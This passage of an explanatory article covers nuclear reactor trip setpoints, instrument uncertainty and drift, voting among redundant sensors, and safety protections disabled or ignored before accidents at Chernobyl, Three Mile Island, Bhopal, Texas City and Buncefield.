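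Steven Hutchins of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, objected in *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141* (2014) that the NRC had already approved a method that accepts 5%. In the invented example, allowing 5% would reduce the random part from 5.4 points to 4.4 and raise the limiting setpoint to about 112.6%. A lower setpoint causes more needless trips, a concern that the reactor developer NuScale also raised.

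After receiving many comments, the NRC dropped the 2014 draft, waited for a revised industry standard, and endorsed the new edition without exceptions. Paul Rebstock, the draft's technical lead, filed a formal non-concurrence. A commenter in the NRC responses interpreted the non-concurrence as a request for a requirement stricter than 95/95. The agency made no changes as a result.

### A vendor's sample calculation

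Babcock & Wilcox worked through a sample calculation for a pressure channel, using typical figures. Pressures are in psig, or pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure. The instrument's span is 1,100 psi, and pressure in normal operation goes no higher than 892 psig.

The company lists seven random errors and no biases. The largest, 27.5 psi, is for environmental effects such as temperature and humidity. Drift is 13.75 psi, the tolerance allowed in setting the instrument is 5.5 psi, and the other four are each below 3 psi. The square root of the sum of the squares of all seven is 31.4 psi.

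| Value | Pressure (psig) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical limit | 1,047.0 | Safety analysis |
| Limiting trip setpoint | 1,015.6 | Analytical limit minus 31.4 |
| Upper allowable value | 975.7 | Nominal setpoint plus 15.1 |
| Nominal trip setpoint | 960.6 | Limiting setpoint minus a margin of 55.0 |
| Lower allowable value | 945.5 | Nominal setpoint minus 15.1 |
| Top of normal range | 892.0 | Plant operation |

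The nominal trip setpoint is the value technicians aim for. It is 86.4 psi below the analytical limit, and 55 psi of that is a discretionary margin, which the company attributes to engineering judgement. The 27.5 psi allowance for the surroundings is also deliberately high, and without it the total uncertainty would be only 15.1 psi. The setpoint is given to a tenth of a psi, but most of its distance from the analytical limit comes from judgement. The margin can't grow indefinitely, because the nominal setpoint is only 68.6 psi above the normal range and lowering it would risk spurious trips.

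Technicians test the channel at regular intervals, record the setpoint as they find it, and adjust it if necessary. In this example, they must leave it within 5.5 psi of the nominal setpoint, a limit called the as-left tolerance. At the next test, it is allowed to be up to 15.1 psi from nominal, a limit called the as-found tolerance. The as-found tolerance covers drift, the accuracy of the instrument and the test equipment, and the setting tolerance. It excludes the effects of accident conditions, which aren't present during the test.

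A reading of 963 psig would need no action. At 970, the channel still counts as working, but technicians have to reset it. At 980, it counts as inoperable, even though it would still have tripped 67 psi below the analytical limit. A channel that reads 940 is also inoperable, although it would have tripped early. Both count as inoperable because an instrument that has moved further than expected may be faulty, and its next error could be in the dangerous direction.

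A tighter tolerance catches more faulty instruments but also flags more healthy ones. In its 2014 draft, the NRC recommended a band that contains 95% of the movements expected from a healthy instrument, so about one in 20 tests of healthy instruments raises a false alarm.

More accurate instruments can also make a plant more money. Another anonymous commenter in the NRC responses lists more than two dozen US plants that got permission to raise their power by 1.3% to 1.7% with the help of more accurate flow meters. In 2006 the LaSalle plant asked to raise the limit on its cooling water from 100°F to 101.5°F, citing better thermometers. The NRC refused because the owner hadn't shown that they were accurate enough. These were operating limits rather than trip setpoints, but owners have the same incentive with both, since arguing successfully that an error is smaller gives them more room to operate.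 The 2014 draft recommended better instruments or more frequent calibration where the allowance for error restricts operation, and strongly discouraged shrinking the allowance itself.

### Trips that use rates or several variables

A fixed limit on power gives little warning if power is low and rising fast, as it can be during start-up. Engineers measure the speed of the rise by the reactor period, *T*, the time power takes to grow by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. Starting from a power of *P*₀, the power after *t* seconds is

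*P* = *P*₀ × *e*^(*t*/*T*)

With a period of 30 seconds, power takes about three and a half minutes to climb from 0.1% to 100%. With a period of 1 second, it takes 7 seconds. Suppose the reactor trips at 118% and the rods take half a second to act. If nothing else slows the rise, power reaches 120% in the first case and about 195% in the second. A trip triggered by a short period can stop the second rise while power is still very low.

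Other trips have a setpoint that changes during operation. In a pressurised-water reactor, ΔT is the rise in the water's temperature as it passes through the core, and it is roughly proportional to power. The fuel tolerates a smaller ΔT when the water is hotter or at lower pressure, because both conditions bring the fuel closer to being covered by an insulating layer of steam. The overtemperature ΔT trip therefore continuously calculates its setpoint from the water's temperature and pressure and the distribution of power in the core.

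A plant's technical specifications, published by the NRC, contain the terms of a related trip, overpower ΔT. In simplified form,

setpoint = ΔT₀ × [*K*₄ − *K*₅*R* − *K*₆(*T* − *T*′) − *f*(Δ*I*)]

Here ΔT₀ is the temperature rise at full power, *T* is now the average temperature of the water, and *T*′ is its normal value at full power. *R* is a signal that grows with how fast *T* is rising, and *f*(Δ*I*) lowers the setpoint when power is too uneven between the top and bottom of the core. The *K*'s are constants.

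Suppose *K*₄ is 1.09 and *K*₆ is 0.001 per degree (both values are invented). If the water is 10 degrees too hot but steady, and power is evenly distributed, the reactor trips when ΔT reaches 1.08 times its full-power value. If the water is also heating up fast enough for the *K*₅ term to reach 0.04, the reactor trips at 1.04 times that value. To allow for error, the actual setpoint at this plant may exceed the calculated one by up to 2% of the instrument's span, equivalent to 3% of power.

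The plant also combines two readings in a simpler way. The reactor trips if the water in a steam generator falls to 16% of the instrument's range, or to 19% if the flows of steam out and feedwater in are also badly mismatched. Checking the flows allows an earlier trip without shutting the reactor down every time the level dips to 19%.

### Drift and missing analysis

Setpoints drifted often in the early years of commercial nuclear power. According to a comment in the NRC responses, which cites an older edition of the guide, setpoints outside their permitted limits were the most frequent abnormal occurrence that US plants reported between January 1972 and June 1973. NRC's *Issue 3* attributes 10% of the event reports that plants filed from 1976 to 1978, or about 258 a year, to drift.

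The NRC judged the effect on safety to be very small, without trying to calculate it. Plants have redundant instruments, and regular tests catch drift. In serious accidents, most of the variables also change so fast that a shifted setpoint hardly delays the trip. If power is rising by 50 points a second, for example, a 3-point error delays the trip by 0.06 seconds. The NRC conceded that redundancy is the weak part of the argument. Redundant instruments are identical and sense the same variable under the same conditions, so they may well drift together. The review that raised the issue gave no count of how often this had happened.

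Mechanical devices can drift further. The NRC found that one design of relief valve at boiling-water reactors typically opened 3% to 10% away from its set pressure, and in the worst case 18.5% away, when the usual allowance was 3%.

The Instrument Society of America (now ISA) set up a subcommittee on drift in 1975, and its first standard followed in 1982. Many older plants had also set their allowable values without a consistent, formal analysis of how the instruments would perform, according to the NRC guide of 2021. When owners did the calculations properly, the results conflicted with the settings in their calibration procedures. Some plants may have operated outside their permitted limits as a result.

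NRC staff and the reactor maker Westinghouse disagreed about which number should be the legal setting. The staff had used the allowable value in their standard specifications. Westinghouse argued for the trip setpoint, because technicians choose an instrument's setting when they calibrate it but can't control how far it drifts before the next test. In *Proposed Final Revision 3 to Regulatory Guide 1.105* (1999), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, blamed the disagreement on varying methods and the lack of a consistent definition of the allowable value. Everyone involved agreed that this wasn't a safety issue, but it affected which test results counted as violations. Since 2006 the NRC has told plants to check whether the setting found at each test is within the as-found tolerance of where it was left, so that a large change in either direction prompts an investigation.

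The longest dispute is over how to add up drift. A manufacturer might specify drift of 0.25% of span per six months, while the plant calibrates the instrument only every 24 months. Adding the drift for the four six-month periods gives 1%, but taking the square root of the sum of the squares gives 0.5%.

The choice of rule can move the setpoint by several points. Suppose the 3-point error in the invented example is six months of drift and the plant tests every 24 months. The square-root rule gives 6 points of drift and a limiting setpoint of 109.5%, while direct addition gives 12 points and 104.2%. The lower setpoint would leave a reactor running at 100% only 4.2 points of room.

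In its 2014 draft the NRC insisted on direct addition. The companies whose comments Hutchins submitted agreed that this was the cautious choice for the setpoint, but thought it could give absurdly large figures over long intervals. They also made the good safety argument that a large drift allowance widens the as-found tolerance, so a failing instrument can pass its test. The 2018 standard accepts that, for caution, the uncertainty should tend to be large when engineers set the trip and small when they judge a test.

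The right way to combine drift over several periods depends on how the instrument drifts. Direct addition is correct if it drifts steadily in one direction, while the square-root rule is correct if each period's drift is independent of the last, as Babcock & Wilcox assumes. Test records could show which assumption fits each type of instrument. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, has studied drift for years, but according to a comment in the NRC responses, its representative told a committee meeting in November 2019 that non-disclosure agreements prevented it from sharing the raw data with the regulator.

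## False reactor trips and voting among redundant sensors

A cautious setpoint makes spurious trips more likely, and these trips carry their own risks. Engineers can prevent many of them by installing several sensors and requiring some of the sensors to agree before the reactor trips. This works well unless a single fault disables all the sensors at once.

### What a spurious trip costs

The obvious cost of a false trip is lost electricity sales. US reactors that tripped in the last five years took about 11 days on average to get back to 95% power, according to NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a running tally compiled from official reports. That average includes trips that followed real breakdowns, so a false trip probably costs less. But even a two-day shutdown of a 1,000-megawatt reactor costs its owner $1.9 million in sales at $40 a megawatt-hour.

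A trip also stresses the plant's thick steel parts, because their surfaces cool faster than their interiors. Designers therefore allow for a limited number of trips over a plant's life.

The fuel keeps producing heat after the control rods are in, and other equipment has to remove it. In 1989 the NRC had records of 43 cases since January 1984 in which human error or another equipment failure complicated the recovery from a spurious trip. Spurious trips were common then. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's self-assessment body, counted 4.4 unplanned automatic trips per reactor per year in 1984 and 1985, in a report quoted by the NRC. The protection system caused 22% of them, or about one per reactor per year.

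Operators can't ignore an automatic trip the way they can ignore an alarm, but after several false trips they may distrust the system and look less carefully for a cause before restarting.

### How voting works

Suppose each channel, meaning a sensor and its electronics, has a 1% chance of failing to signal when there is danger and a 1% chance of signalling at any given moment when there is none. Suppose also that channels fail independently.

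If either of two channels can trip the reactor, a danger goes unnoticed only when both fail, and the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But either channel can also cause a false trip, so the chance of one is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If both channels must agree before the reactor trips, the chance of missing a danger becomes 1.99% and the chance of a false trip becomes 1 in 10,000.

In general, if *k* of *n* channels must agree, it takes *k* false signals to cause a false trip and *n* − *k* + 1 failures to miss a danger. A two-of-four system therefore misses a danger when at least three channels fail:

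4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

It trips falsely when at least two channels signal falsely:

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006

| Channels that must agree | False trips per million safe moments | Missed trips per million dangers | Missed trips if 5% of failures hit every channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 of 2 | 19,900 | 100 | 590 |
| 2 of 2 | 100 | 19,900 | 19,400 |
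| 2 of 3 | 298 | 298 | 769 |
| 2 of 4 | 592 | 4 | 503 |

With only two channels, engineers have to trade safety against availability, the share of the time the plant can run. One-of-two voting misses very few dangers but causes nearly twice as many false trips as a single channel. Two-of-two voting almost eliminates false trips but misses twice as many dangers as a single channel. A third channel makes the tradeoff less severe, because two-of-three voting causes fewer false trips and misses fewer dangers than a single channel.

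Moving from two-of-three to two-of-four voting prevents 294 missed trips per million dangerous moments and adds 294 false trips per million safe ones. With 1,000 safe moments for each dangerous one, the fourth channel is worth having only if a missed trip is more than 1,000 times as bad as a false one. Core damage could easily be that bad, but a missed automatic trip won't always cause it, since operators can still trip the reactor by hand.

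The fourth channel is also convenient. Technicians can take one channel out of service for testing and still have two-of-three voting among the rest.

### When the channels fail together

The last column of the table shows the results when channels don't always fail independently. There, 5% of each channel's failures are assumed to be common-cause failures, in which something disables all the channels at once, such as a manufacturing defect or a mistake in the calibration procedure. The probability of a common-cause failure is then 5% of 1%, or 500 in a million, however many channels there are.

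If 5% of channel failures are shared, missed trips in a two-of-four system rise from 4 per million to 503, almost 130 times as many. Replacing one-of-two voting with two-of-four cuts missed trips by 96% if failures are independent, but by only 15% if 5% of them are shared. Halving the shared fraction would cut the two-of-four system's missed trips from 503 per million to about 254, a reduction that no number of extra identical channels could achieve.

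Shared faults can also cause false trips. If 5% of each channel's false signals came from faults that affect all four channels at once, the two-of-four system would have about 1,030 false trips per million safe moments, up from 592.

The 5% is an assumption, and the real figure is hard to establish for any particular system. Liu, Ma and Lane, of Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC, write that there is little operating experience with digital controls and that the usual risk models represent the dependence between hardware and software poorly. Four channels running the same program could all have the same bug.

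### The Salem failures

In February 1983, the sensors and their voting worked at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey, but both of the circuit breakers they controlled failed to open twice in four days. The breakers were in series and carried the current that held up the control rods, so opening either one would have dropped the rods. If each breaker had failed independently once in every 100 trips, both would have failed together once in 10,000 trips.

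The failure that the staff noticed came on 25 February, during reactor startup. When the water in a steam generator fell low enough to require a trip, the protection system sent a valid signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later, according to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, a report on the NRC's response.

The manual trip worked because it used a different part of the same breakers. The automatic signal cut the voltage to each breaker's undervoltage device, which should then have released the breaker. The manual switch sent current to a separate coil, called a shunt trip, which forced the breaker open. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear of the undervoltage devices from improper maintenance. The two breakers were supposed to back each other up, but they used the same type of device and were both poorly maintained.

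While investigating, the staff discovered that the automatic trip had also failed on 22 February, before an operator tripped the reactor by hand. Nobody noticed the failure at the time, and workers restarted the reactor even though the plant's computer had recorded it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. The NRC later required a proper review after every trip.

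There had been earlier warnings. One breaker failed during a trip at Salem's other reactor on 6 January, according to an NRC analysis, and single breakers of the type used at Unit 1 had failed before. A single failure in a redundant system is easy to treat as a minor repair because the other breaker still opens and no immediate harm results.

Nobody was hurt, and the reactor was at fairly low power on 25 February. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, a paper on the failures, calls the event mild in itself but potentially much more serious. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then. It also had the automatic signal connected to the shunt trip, so each breaker had two different ways to open.

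### The failure-to-scram rule

Regulators had worried since the mid-1960s about this kind of failure, which they call an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS). In an ATWS, a fairly ordinary upset occurs and the reactor fails to trip. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* describes a decade of studies and counter-studies in which the industry resisted new requirements. In 1973 the NRC's predecessor set a target that the chance of such an event causing serious harm off site should be below 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. It had no good way to check whether a reactor met the target, because such events were too rare to observe.

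In a study made before the rule, NRC staff estimated the frequency of potentially serious events at about 2 in 10,000 per reactor per year and recommended a goal of 1 in a million. They considered a second scram system of a different design but had seen no completely acceptable proposal for one. They also doubted that plants could reduce ordinary upsets enough to reach the goal. They preferred equipment that would limit the damage if a trip failed.

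The NRC had set up a task force on the subject in July 1982, seven months before Salem, and it adopted the rule in June 1984. The current text is in eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*. It requires different equipment for different designs:

- Every pressurised-water reactor needs a separate system that starts the emergency feedwater and trips the turbine.
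- Pressurised-water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox also need a second scram system.
- Boiling-water reactors need a second way to insert the control rods, and a system that can inject a neutron-absorbing solution.

The backup systems for feedwater and control rods must be diverse, meaning that they work differently from the ordinary trip system. In the invented example, adding a second system that fails 1% of the time and shares no faults with the first would cut missed trips from 503 per million to about 5. A mediocre system with a different design can therefore reduce missed trips further than extra copies of a good one can.

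The rule requires diversity only from the sensor's output onwards, so both systems may rely on the same sensors, and a wrong reading could cause both to fail. It also doesn't require a second scram system at Westinghouse reactors, such as the two at Salem.

The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the rule "too little, too late", because other measures had already reduced the hazard. Fewer ordinary upsets must have helped. If each trip signal is equally likely to fail, a reactor that needs a tenth as many trips will have a tenth as many failures to trip.

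### How often US reactors trip

In the early 1980s the average US reactor tripped automatically about 5.5 times a year, according to letters by INPO's president, Zack Pate, which Taylor (1989) sent to the NRC's commissioners in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*. INPO reported a decrease in trips, but an NRC official put the 1983 average at 6.5, which looked like an increase. Pate concluded that the higher figure must also include manual trips, trips during start-up tests and other signals from the protection system.

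INPO reported that the rate of automatic reactor trips fell by a factor of 3.5 between 1980 and 1988. By 1995 it had fallen by almost 90%, according to an industry figure in *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1996).

*Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) provides a more consistent series for later years. It classifies unplanned trips, both automatic and manual, from 1988 to 2022. The largest category is trips whose cause didn't directly affect the systems that remove heat from the core. At boiling-water reactors, these fell from 3.09 per year of operation in 1988 to 0.74 in 1997. The rate then moved between about 0.5 and 1.1 until 2020, and was 0.44 in 2022. At pressurised-water reactors, it was 0.37 in 2022.

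NukeWorker counted an average of 41 trips a year across the US reactor fleet over the last five full years, and 19 in 2026 up to 10 November, about half the usual pace. About 60% of the trips since 2011 were automatic. If that share applies to the recent average, each of the 90-odd US reactors trips automatically about once every four years on average.

The decline has not been perfectly steady. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) reported around 40 unplanned trips by late August 2019 and said the year's total could approach 60, a 25% increase over 2018. The later average suggests any increase didn't last. The article also said the NRC had ended its Industry Trends Program in 2016 and no longer routinely released such data. The agency now has a public dashboard of trips.

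### Why the rate fell

A plant can reduce trips by having fewer upsets or by making its protection less sensitive, and only the first is clearly an improvement. Feedwater failures suggest that much of the decline in trips came from fewer upsets. Johnson and Ma found 22 trips involving a loss of feedwater in 1988 and five in 2022, an 80% fall in the rate per year of operation. A plant could hardly have avoided these trips by adjusting a setpoint, because a reactor cannot run for long without feedwater.

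Groups of plant owners had worked on improving their feedwater systems. INPO also collected trip rates from every utility, asked each to set goals for 1990, and circulated the results so that companies could compare themselves. Utilities had a financial reason to take part. INPO estimated in 1988 that fewer trips, better thermal efficiency and less radioactive waste were together saving the industry $900 million a year.

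No one ran an experiment that could separate these causes. Pate argued that pressure from the regulator was unnecessary because the decline was under way before the NRC began tracking trips in the mid-1980s. INPO had an interest in that conclusion, but the dates do support his claim about when the decline began.

### Whether counting trips discourages needed ones

Pate had been warning the NRC since 1985 that its attention to trip counts could make an operator hesitate to trip a reactor that needed it. He compared this to an aviation regulator pressuring pilots to fly. In his 1989 letter, he reported that the NRC had mentioned automatic trips in 37 of 61 recent plant assessments, often praising a low number or implying that a high one should come down. He also cited several events since early 1988 in which operators were slow to trip a reactor by hand, though he conceded that he couldn't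 directly attribute the delays to NRC pressure.

His best evidence came from a plant where workers became reluctant to report defects after the NRC's regional office pressed for a smaller backlog of maintenance orders. INPO's inspectors then found that an exceptionally large share of the defects they saw were missing from the plant's records.

The NRC replied that it knew of no case of its indicators leading a plant to do something unsafe. It already left manual trips out of its performance indicator so that operators wouldn't hesitate to trip the reactor, but it refused Pate's request to stop tracking them. If only automatic trips counted, operators could improve the figure by tripping the reactor by hand just before the automatic system did. The NRC had seen one possible instance of this. It largely agreed with Pate about maintenance, since its own staff had found plants manipulating backlog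 figures, especially where they had goals to meet and were compared with other plants.

In 2000 the NRC reversed its position on manual trips. Its new oversight process counted them together with automatic trips, as unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation (about 80% of a year). The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) objected less than three weeks before the process began. According to NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000), Chairman Richard Meserve replied that the people who developed the indicator, including plant owners, hadn't expected it to discourage operators from tripping reactors manually. He kept the indicator but asked for a quick review of it.

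The NRC and the industry then spent six months testing a replacement indicator that counted "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead. Both indicators counted the same eight trips. But when NRC staff checked the records for 2000, they found that the replacement would probably have missed 13 of that year's 92 trips. The NRC (2002) kept the original, adding that the new wording wouldn't have removed the operators' supposed reason to hesitate. The trial provided almost no evidence about whether operators were holding back, because it compared two ways of counting and included only eight trips.

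Any such incentive is probably strongest just below a threshold. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* describes how a fourth trip in 2016 moved Salem's Unit 2 from green, the NRC's best rating for this indicator, to white. Before that trip, everyone at the plant could have known that one more would lower the rating.

Operators still trip reactors by hand. They started 315 of the 779 trips that NukeWorker has logged since 2011, although the count can't include trips they should have started but didn't. NEI's position has also shifted. Writing on its behalf, Riti (2026) argues in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* that a separate indicator for trips with complications should be abolished because the main one already counts every unplanned trip, automatic or manual.

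## Safety trips switched off or overridden before major accidents

An automatic trip with good setpoints and redundant sensors is no help once someone has disconnected it. Before or during the accidents at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Texas City and Buncefield, people switched protections off, overrode them, let them decay or ignored their alarms out of habit. They usually had a reason that seemed good at the time, and some had permission. Several of the lost protections would have made no difference, and at Chernobyl the emergency shutdown itself probably did the decisive damage.

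### What the operators at Chernobyl blocked

In April 1986 engineers at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, planned to test whether a turbine that was spinning down could power an emergency pump for 40 to 50 seconds, until the diesel generators took over. They would run the test on Unit 4 just before a routine shutdown. They saw it as an electrical test and paid little attention to nuclear safety.

An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported on the accident twice. IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), better known as INSAG-1, relied on what Soviet experts had just told a meeting in Vienna, and blamed mainly the operators' errors and violations. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, had the benefit of six years of further analysis and of a Soviet commission's report that was much harder on the designers.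 The group's view of the blocked protections changed a good deal:

| Protection | Operators' reason, as reported in 1986 | Judgement in INSAG-1 | Judgement in INSAG-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | To keep it from starting needlessly during the test | Violated a safety principle but played no part in the explosion | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it didn't affect the accident |
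| Trips on water level and steam pressure in the steam drums | To keep fluctuations from stopping the test | A serious violation | The level trip still worked at a lower setting, and the rules allowed the pressure change |
| Trip on loss of both turbines | To be able to repeat the test | This trip would have saved the reactor | The rules required the block at low power, and the trip might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |

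Staff at Chernobyl disabled the reactor's emergency cooling at 14:00 on 25 April. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers, they removed the pump fuses and chained and padlocked the valves shut, apparently because they feared that cold water would shock the hot core. The grid controller then asked the plant to keep generating, so the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours with no emergency cooling. The chief engineer had approved the bypass for the test, but nobody had planned for that delay. INSAG-7 treats the long bypass as a sign of how lightly the plant's staff took reactor protection.

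The two reports differ most on the turbine trip. It would have activated when the test began, 36 seconds before an operator pressed the shutdown button. But it would have inserted the same control rods as the button did, and by 1992 those rods were the main suspected cause of the accident.

The Soviet commission confirmed four violations: the staff ran the reactor with too few control rods in the core, disconnected the emergency cooling completely, left the water-level trip at the wrong setting and ran some pumps too fast. The commission believed that only the shortage of rods contributed to the explosion.

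### How the shutdown sped up the reaction

Chernobyl's control rods moved through vertical channels of water. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons, with a length of graphite hanging below it. When operators raised a rod, the graphite filled the space the absorber had left and kept out water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. With a rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out, and the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

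This effect is small if enough rods are already partly inserted, because their absorbers start to work at once. Operators tracked how much control was still in the core using the operating reactivity margin, expressed as a number of standard rods. The rules required them to shut the reactor down immediately if the margin fell to 15. INSAG-7 reprints calculations in which a shutdown slowed the reaction strongly at a margin of about 30 rods. At 15 rods, it slowed the reaction only weakly for the first six seconds, and at 7 it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds.

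The margin just before the test was 8. Unit 4's power had dropped to 30 megawatts shortly after midnight, causing a build-up of xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons. Operators raised most of the rods to compensate, but could get the power back only to 200 megawatts, when the test called for at least 700. At such low power the reactor was also unstable, because any extra steam in the core sped up the reaction, which made more steam.

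The Chernobyl test began at 01:23:04 on 26 April 1986, and an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button 36 seconds later. The Soviet commission couldn't establish why, since it found no earlier reading that would have required action. In its reconstruction, power rose by a factor of several tens within about five seconds, fuel channels burst, and the damage jammed the control rods halfway down. Two workers died that night and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

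INSAG-1 describes the Chernobyl shutdown as too late and too slow, and does not mention that it could make things worse. INSAG-7, the group's 1992 account, is probably closer to the truth, but it isn't certain. It calls the control rods' effect "probably a decisive contributory factor" and leaves open what started the power rise. One Soviet institute calculated that the rods alone couldn't have done enough damage. In the models, a 20% change in the assumed starting distribution of power could double the size of the surge.

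Physicists had measured the effect in late 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and during the start-up of Chernobyl Unit 4. The chief designer told other plants about it and proposed limiting the number of fully raised rods to 150. Nobody put the limit into the operating rules, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

The margin was also poorly suited to serve as a trigger. A low margin set off no alarm or automatic trip. The computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each result. Operators thought the limit was meant to help them keep the power evenly spread, and didn't know that the emergency shutdown depended on it to work properly. According to INSAG-1, the operator started the test after seeing a printout that showed too low a margin, but the group later thought he probably didn't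 know the figure.

The strongest evidence against the reactor's design is a hypothetical case from the Soviet commission in which nobody breaks a rule. An automatic system cuts the reactor from full power to 200–300 megawatts when the margin is 26 rods, which is permitted. Within about an hour, xenon could bring the margin below 15 rods. The rules would then require a shutdown, which could repeat the accident.

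The designers made some of these choices deliberately, with false alarms in mind. They preferred a controlled power reduction to a fast, complete shutdown because these reactors supplied a large share of the power on their grids. They also had operators switch the water-level trip between its two settings by hand, because automatic switching would have caused unnecessary shutdowns. After the accident, engineers developed a system that inserts rods in 2.5 seconds.

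INSAG-7 still faults the operators for changing the test on the spot, without stopping to think, when they couldn't reach the planned power. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's former deputy chief engineer and not a neutral party, thought the revised report was too harsh on one point. In Nuclear Engineering International, he denied that the high flow of cooling water had made the reactor unstable.

### Three Mile Island and decay heat

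On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor trip worked, dropping the control rods eight seconds later and ending the chain reaction. But about a third of the cooling water escaped over the next 100 minutes, and part of the core melted.

A tripped reactor isn't yet safe because of decay heat, the heat that radioactive fission products go on giving off after shutdown. A rough formula for it, as a fraction of full power, is

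0.062 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)]

where *t* is the time since shutdown and *T* is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. After three months of running, decay heat is about 6% of full power one second after the trip, 1% after an hour and 0.4% after a day. Unit 2 produced about 2,800 megawatts of heat at full power. One per cent of that is 28 megawatts, enough to boil away about 12 kilograms of water every second at atmospheric pressure. No control rod can switch this off, so the reactor needs cooling for days.

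The water escaped through a relief valve that opened as designed and then stuck. A light in the control room showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. Within another three minutes, the operators had stopped one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

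The operators did this because they thought the system was too full. The vessel around the core had no water-level instrument because it was always full in normal operation, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The operators instead judged the water level from the pressuriser, a connected tank that controls the pressure, where the level was rising. They had been trained never to let this tank fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. But the level was rising because steam was forming in the core and pushing water into the pressuriser.

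This override caused the outcome. If the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the plant would probably have suffered only an expensive interruption. A complete ban on overriding the pumps would be too strict, because they can start when they aren't needed. But pressure was falling while the water level rose, so the operators should have realized that water was escaping. A rule requiring both readings to be normal before anyone cut the flow would have kept the pumps on.

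The crew was also used to high temperatures in the pipe below the relief valve. One procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, but a small leak had kept the pipe at around that temperature for some time, so the crew discounted the reading when it reached 285°F (141°C). More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

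Two closed valves blocked a second protection, the supply of emergency water to the steam generators. They may have been left closed after a routine test two days earlier. The control room had a warning light for each valve, but a maintenance tag covered one and nobody noticed the other. An operator opened the valves after eight minutes, and the delay had no significant effect.

The releases of radioactivity were very small and had no detectable effect on health. The NRC then required better instruments and operator training, and the accident also led to a system of graduated emergency classes.

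### Bhopal, Texas City and Buncefield

Protections at process plants more often failed through neglect. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very toxic liquid, at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction heated the tank until it vented gas over the city, killing thousands of people. Official and company investigators agreed that several protections were out of action. Union Carbide blamed sabotage for the water, but scientists working for the Indian government did not.

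About six months earlier, managers had shut off the refrigeration meant to keep the liquid near freezing. The tank then stayed warmer than its alarm setting, which made the temperature alarm useless. A scrubber for neutralising escaping gas was on standby because production had stopped. Workers had also disconnected the flare, which should have burned off the gas, so that they could replace a corroded pipe. Each step saved money or trouble at a plant that wasn't making the chemical at the time, although the tank was still full of it. Refrigeration would at least have slowed the reaction and given people more time. The scrubber and flare would probably have failed anyway, because they were designed for much smaller releases.

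At BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) lists several instruments that had failed. Shortly before the explosion, the level transmitter read 7.9 feet when the liquid stood at 158 feet. Staff had reported the transmitter as faulty during the maintenance shutdown, but supervisors went ahead with the restart without having it repaired. The day before the restart, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there wasn't enough time.

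The tower had two high-level alarms. The first sounded at 3:09 a.m., but the operator kept filling the tower. The second, set a few inches higher, failed to sound. It might not have helped, since the first had so little effect. An automatic trip that shut off the feed would have helped, but the tower didn't have one.

A silent alarm can also mislead people. When pressure in the tower jumped, about six minutes before the explosion, the drum that caught any overflow was filling with liquid, but its alarm was broken. The board operator saw that the alarm had not sounded, concluded that the trouble was leftover gas, and carried on reducing the pressure.

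Nine months later, at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people. British investigators found that the tank's gauge had stuck, as it had 14 times in the previous three and a half months. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow. After each test of the switch, someone had to padlock its test lever in the working position. The people who used the switch didn't understand what the padlock was for and had left it off, so the switch didn't work. Either a sound gauge or a working switch would probably have prevented the explosion.

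Very few of these people set out to defeat a safety system, and the ways in which they lost their protections call for different remedies:

| How the protection was lost | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
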